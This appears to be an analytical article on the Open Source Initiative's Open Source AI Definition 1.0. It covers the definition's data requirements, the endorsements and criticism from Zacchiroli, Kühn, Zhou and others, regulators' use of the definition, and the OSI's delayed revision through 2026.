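The OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 at All Things Open, an industry conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. It met neither of Zacchiroli's demands, on training data and on labels, but he endorsed it. The following week he defended it on LWN against critics who shared many of his objections.

### What the text requires

Version 1.0 restates the four freedoms and adds that people can exercise them only if they have the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative defines this form as code, parameters and data information.

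Developers must release all the code they used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence. The parameters need only "OSI-approved terms", because of doubts about whether anyone can license them. Developers who call only their weights open source must still publish the corresponding code and data information.

Data information has to be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It has three parts:

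1. a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developers cannot share, with its origin and how they selected, labelled and filtered it;
2. a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it;
3. a list of all training data that people can get from third parties, for a fee if necessary, and where to get it.

The definition does not tell developers to publish a dataset. The OSI is stricter in its FAQ, where it says that developers must share open data and that the preferred form includes "all legally shareable data". The two documents seem to conflict over a company that built its own dataset and could lawfully publish it, but would rather not. A thorough description of the data appears to be enough under the definition, but the model should fail under the FAQ.

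### Who endorsed it, and why

At the launch, the Open Source Initiative named 13 individual endorsers, including Zacchiroli, Felix Reda, Shuji Sado and Victor Lu, his fellow reviewer of Llama 2. He also appears under Software Heritage on the Initiative's longer list, *Endorser organizations*, with a statement written on the archive's behalf.

In it he wrote that AI systems trained on the archive should be available to everyone with as few restrictions as possible, and that those complying with the OSAID would give their users "full transparency on how they were built". He said Software Heritage had been "involved and vocal" in shaping version 1.0, but did not mention that he had wanted a stricter text. He added that Software Heritage looked forward to working on later versions as developers gained experience with open datasets.

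The promise of full transparency is easier to defend for models trained on Software Heritage's archive than for those trained on most other data. The archive is public, so if a developer lists the files used to train a model, anyone can find them. Users of a model trained on patient records would have only a description of the data.

Other endorsers' reasons help explain why someone who wanted the data might still endorse the definition. Percy Liang, who directs a research centre on large AI models at Stanford, was glad that developers would at least have to publish their complete data-processing code, which he considered the biggest influence on a model's quality. Meta had not published such code for Llama. In the Open Source Initiative's press release (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla conceded that the position on data might not be perfect, but feared that a "gold standard" no developer would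 meet could backfire.

Some supporters may have thought they were endorsing a stricter definition. Holger Dyroff of the Open Source Business Alliance, a German trade association, wrote that a model's data must be available in a form that lets others understand the model and, if necessary, reproduce it. He accepted synthetic data or detailed documentation as substitutes where the law restricted sharing the data. AWS's open source team had asked for something close to this in May, and the OSI had turned them down.

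### The exchange on LWN

The day after the release, members of the OSI's board took questions at the conference. Brockmeier (2024) reported on the session for LWN in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*. Many comments below his article were hostile, including one from a reader who wrote that the OSI had made itself obsolete.

On 3 November, Zacchiroli sided with a reader who disliked the tone of the debate. *Don't get all the hate* (zack, 2024) described the dispute as "legitimate policy disagreements" and said that the way it was being conducted weakened the free software movement against its real opponents. He wrote that "Meta & friends" were calling systems open source that would never pass the OSAID, and were lobbying regulators to accept their own meaning of the term. He added that they could meanwhile enjoy watching the infighting.

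A reader called lmb replied the next day. lmb agreed that such systems fell short and that the OSAID was better than nothing, but disagreed that criticising it did harm. lmb argued that the OSI had chosen "a very comprehensive single term with zero differentiation" when it could have done otherwise, and that people were entitled to judge it as the authority it claimed to be. lmb also asked how a developer was supposed to comply, since the OSI had not said which terms it would approve for all the extra information.

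In another comment, lmb wrote that nobody would call a program open source if it came with only a description of its source code and directions for getting access, perhaps by buying it. To lmb, the Software Freedom Conservancy, by contrast, seemed to have "their act and vision together".

Zacchiroli answered on LWN on 5 November. He disclosed his part in the Conservancy's statement on AI-assisted programming and said he was very close to its position in general. But he pointed out that the Conservancy's Bradley Kühn had not settled the question of training data. He argued that the legal, strategic and philosophical details were complicated, and that reducing them to "require-data=good, do-not-require-data=bad" would serve no one well in the long term.

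lmb replied within twenty minutes that systems with good reasons to keep their data closed, such as medical ones, just didn't have to be called open source. lmb thought open data should be the default for that label, and that the OSI should have produced something more nuanced.

zack said he completely agreed about nuance. He described his failed attempts to get two terms or four levels, and wrote that he regretted "having lost that battle too". He still thought the OSAID was "better than nothing, given the current state of the AI industry", and expected it to play a positive role in upcoming regulation.

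By the end, the two agreed on most of the substance. Zacchiroli had himself raised lmb's main complaint, about the single label, with the OSI. They disagreed about what to do after the OSI had rejected it. Zacchiroli wanted critics to direct their criticism at Meta, while lmb thought the OSI's influence was a reason to keep pressing it.

### Kühn's case for waiting

Three days after the release, Kühn published the essay *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). He wrote that he did not yet know whether developers had to train on public data under free licences to respect users' rights, and that he expected the best minds to need at least a decade to work out where the line should be. Zacchiroli quoted this passage and called it "spot on".

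But he left out the sentences in between. In one, Kühn said he believed such data was "the ideal and preferred form for modification", which is the OSI's own test. In another, Kühn allowed that there might be an acceptable compromise on data, which would have helped Zacchiroli's argument.

Kühn also drew a very different conclusion from his uncertainty. He thought the OSI should have published "recommendations" instead of a definition, and he announced that he would run for its board to get the OSAID repealed. He noted that the OSD appeared in 1999, at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs such as the GNU C Compiler, whereas in 2024 the OSI had only a handful of language models to study. In his view, by insisting that some existing system must pass, the OSI had treated the habits of the first developers as legitimate. He expected the mistake to last because, once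 companies relied on version 1.0, the OSI would find it almost impossible to tell them that a later version excluded their systems.

The OSI held that it could not wait. Two days before Kühn's essay appeared, Sayeed Choudhury, a board member, had told the audience in Raleigh that pending regulation had spurred the OSI on, because regulators were using the term "open source AI" without defining it. Kühn pointed out in the essay that the OSI had no trademark on "open source" and couldn't stop Meta from using the term, whatever it published. His point holds for Meta's marketing, but legislators can write a definition into law without a trademark, and they would have had less use for provisional recommendations. The case for haste therefore depended largely on whether regulators would adopt the OSAID.

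### Zhou and Debian

Mo Zhou had been in the Llama 2 group with Zacchiroli but came to the opposite view of the definition. Shortly before its release, Zhou wrote to a Debian mailing list that it would do "huge, irreversible" damage to free software. Zhou argued that without data there could be no trust, security or freedom. Having failed to change the OSI's mind, Zhou now wanted Debian to set its own standard.

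Zhou's main example was a model that starts putting advertisements in its answers. If an ordinary program showed advertisements, anyone could delete the code for the pop-up window and recompile, but if the model's developers had hidden its training data, nobody else could find the cause and produce a clean model.

This is too pessimistic about some models that meet the OSAID. Their developers have to publish the filtering and training code and list the public sources. If the advertisements came from crawled web pages that were still online, someone with enough computing power could collect the pages again, filter out the advertisements and retrain the model. But if the advertisements came from data that outsiders can't get, Zhou is right. Outsiders could train the model to stop showing advertisements, but they could not remove the cause or check that it was gone.

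Zhou asked whether Debian needed a general resolution, a formal vote of its developers. Three months later there was little progress. When another developer asked about it in January 2025, Zhou answered, "You know what may happen when there is no deadline." A participant who quoted this in *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2025) offered to help and gave a practical reason for urgency. The media player VLC had just demonstrated automatic subtitles made with Whisper, whose training data is not public. Debian would have to strip such features from popular programs or accept more components it could not rebuild.

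Zacchiroli endorsed the OSAID, but in May 2025 he asked Debian to distinguish between models with and without their data, which the OSI had refused to do.

### Whether regulators used the definition

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, before version 1.0 of the OSAID existed, so it could not have used that definition and has its own test. Article 53 exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks.

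The European Commission kept to that test in its guidelines of July 2025. It ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or impose extra conditions above a certain number of users, but it did not ask for training data or training code. Like all developers of general-purpose models, developers of open source models must still publish a summary of what they trained on.

Zacchiroli's prediction therefore looks too optimistic for Europe. The Commission agrees with the OSI about restrictive licences, which disadvantages companies that limit who may use their models. But a company can qualify for the exemption by releasing little more than a model's weights under a free licence, and such a model would not meet the OSAID. In its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the OSI was still explaining to policymakers why they needed a clear definition.

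The OSI may have had more influence on documents that are not binding. A participant in *Open source in the AI age*, a forum thread from late 2026, linked to the OSI's account of helping the G7 with a typology of AI openness. The participant said that under this typology, developers of open source AI may withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must then provide information about what is missing. This is stricter than version 1.0 and closer to Zacchiroli's original request.

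### What companies call their models

Companies kept calling restricted models open source. In its 2025 report the OSI complained that many people still used "Open Source AI" to mean only open weights. Around the same time, FOSS Force, a news site about free and open source software, interviewed two early critics of the OSAID. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, said that open washing was as much of a problem as before, and that most AI vendors, above all Meta, did not accept the OSI as an authority. Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, had seen a report sponsored by Meta that had its own made-up definition of open source AI. She blamed the OSI for inviting this by adding a second definition when the first already worked.

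The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reported that people still often used "open weights" and "Open Source AI" interchangeably, but that half of the ten most used models in a Mozilla survey had OSI-approved licences. That is a gain for users' rights, although a model with such a licence can still fail the OSAID for lack of code or data information. When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, under a licence with commercial restrictions, it called the model "open-weight", the term Zacchiroli had suggested for models without open data. One announcement is weak evidence of a change of policy, and Meta may have had its own reasons for the wording.

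Infighting also probably did little to help Meta. Pamela Chestek told the audience in Raleigh that the OSI relied on "communal shaming" to deal with open washing, which works better when the community is united, but on Llama it was united. Kühn objected to Meta's use of the term as much as the OSI did, and Chestek noted that a commercial restriction disqualifies a system before anyone needs to argue about data. Meta could ignore them all because none had any power over it.

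### The planned revision

The OSI had always described version 1.0 as provisional. Choudhury called it stable but "not permanent", and the OSI said in its final report that a committee would suggest changes every quarter. At a meeting for affiliates on 27 February 2025 (the date is from Joomla Community Magazine's *The Future of Open Source AI*), the OSI presented a timetable. A working group would record the major problems in 2025, and the OSI would fix them by the last quarter of 2026. In its slides, *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), the OSI called version 1.0 "a conversation starter" and acknowledged that none of the top commercial releases complied with it.

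The work has gone more slowly than that. The OSI was due to give a talk in October 2025 on recommendations to its board for an updated version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). Maffulli left the same month. His permanent successor, Duane O'Brien, was not announced until April 2026. FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) reported that month that he would face a community still concerned about the definition and the previous year's messy board election.

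Under O'Brien, the OSI set up a two-year research fellowship with Duke University, sponsored by Red Hat, AWS, Google, Automattic and Mozilla. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* lists workshops on the OSAID's impact, including "an exploration of potential updates or revisions", which is much less definite than fixing major issues by a set date. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) announced the first of a series of discussions, scheduled for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh.

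A revision could begin with the gap between the definition and the OSI's explanations of it. In its 2025 report, the OSI said that open source AI must come with the complete training data, or with detailed information where distribution isn't possible. Version 1.0 does not contain that condition. Adding it would exclude companies that could share their data but choose not to, and would still allow medical models. Version 1.0 was still the current text when the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) appeared on 10 November, with seven weeks of its original timetable left.
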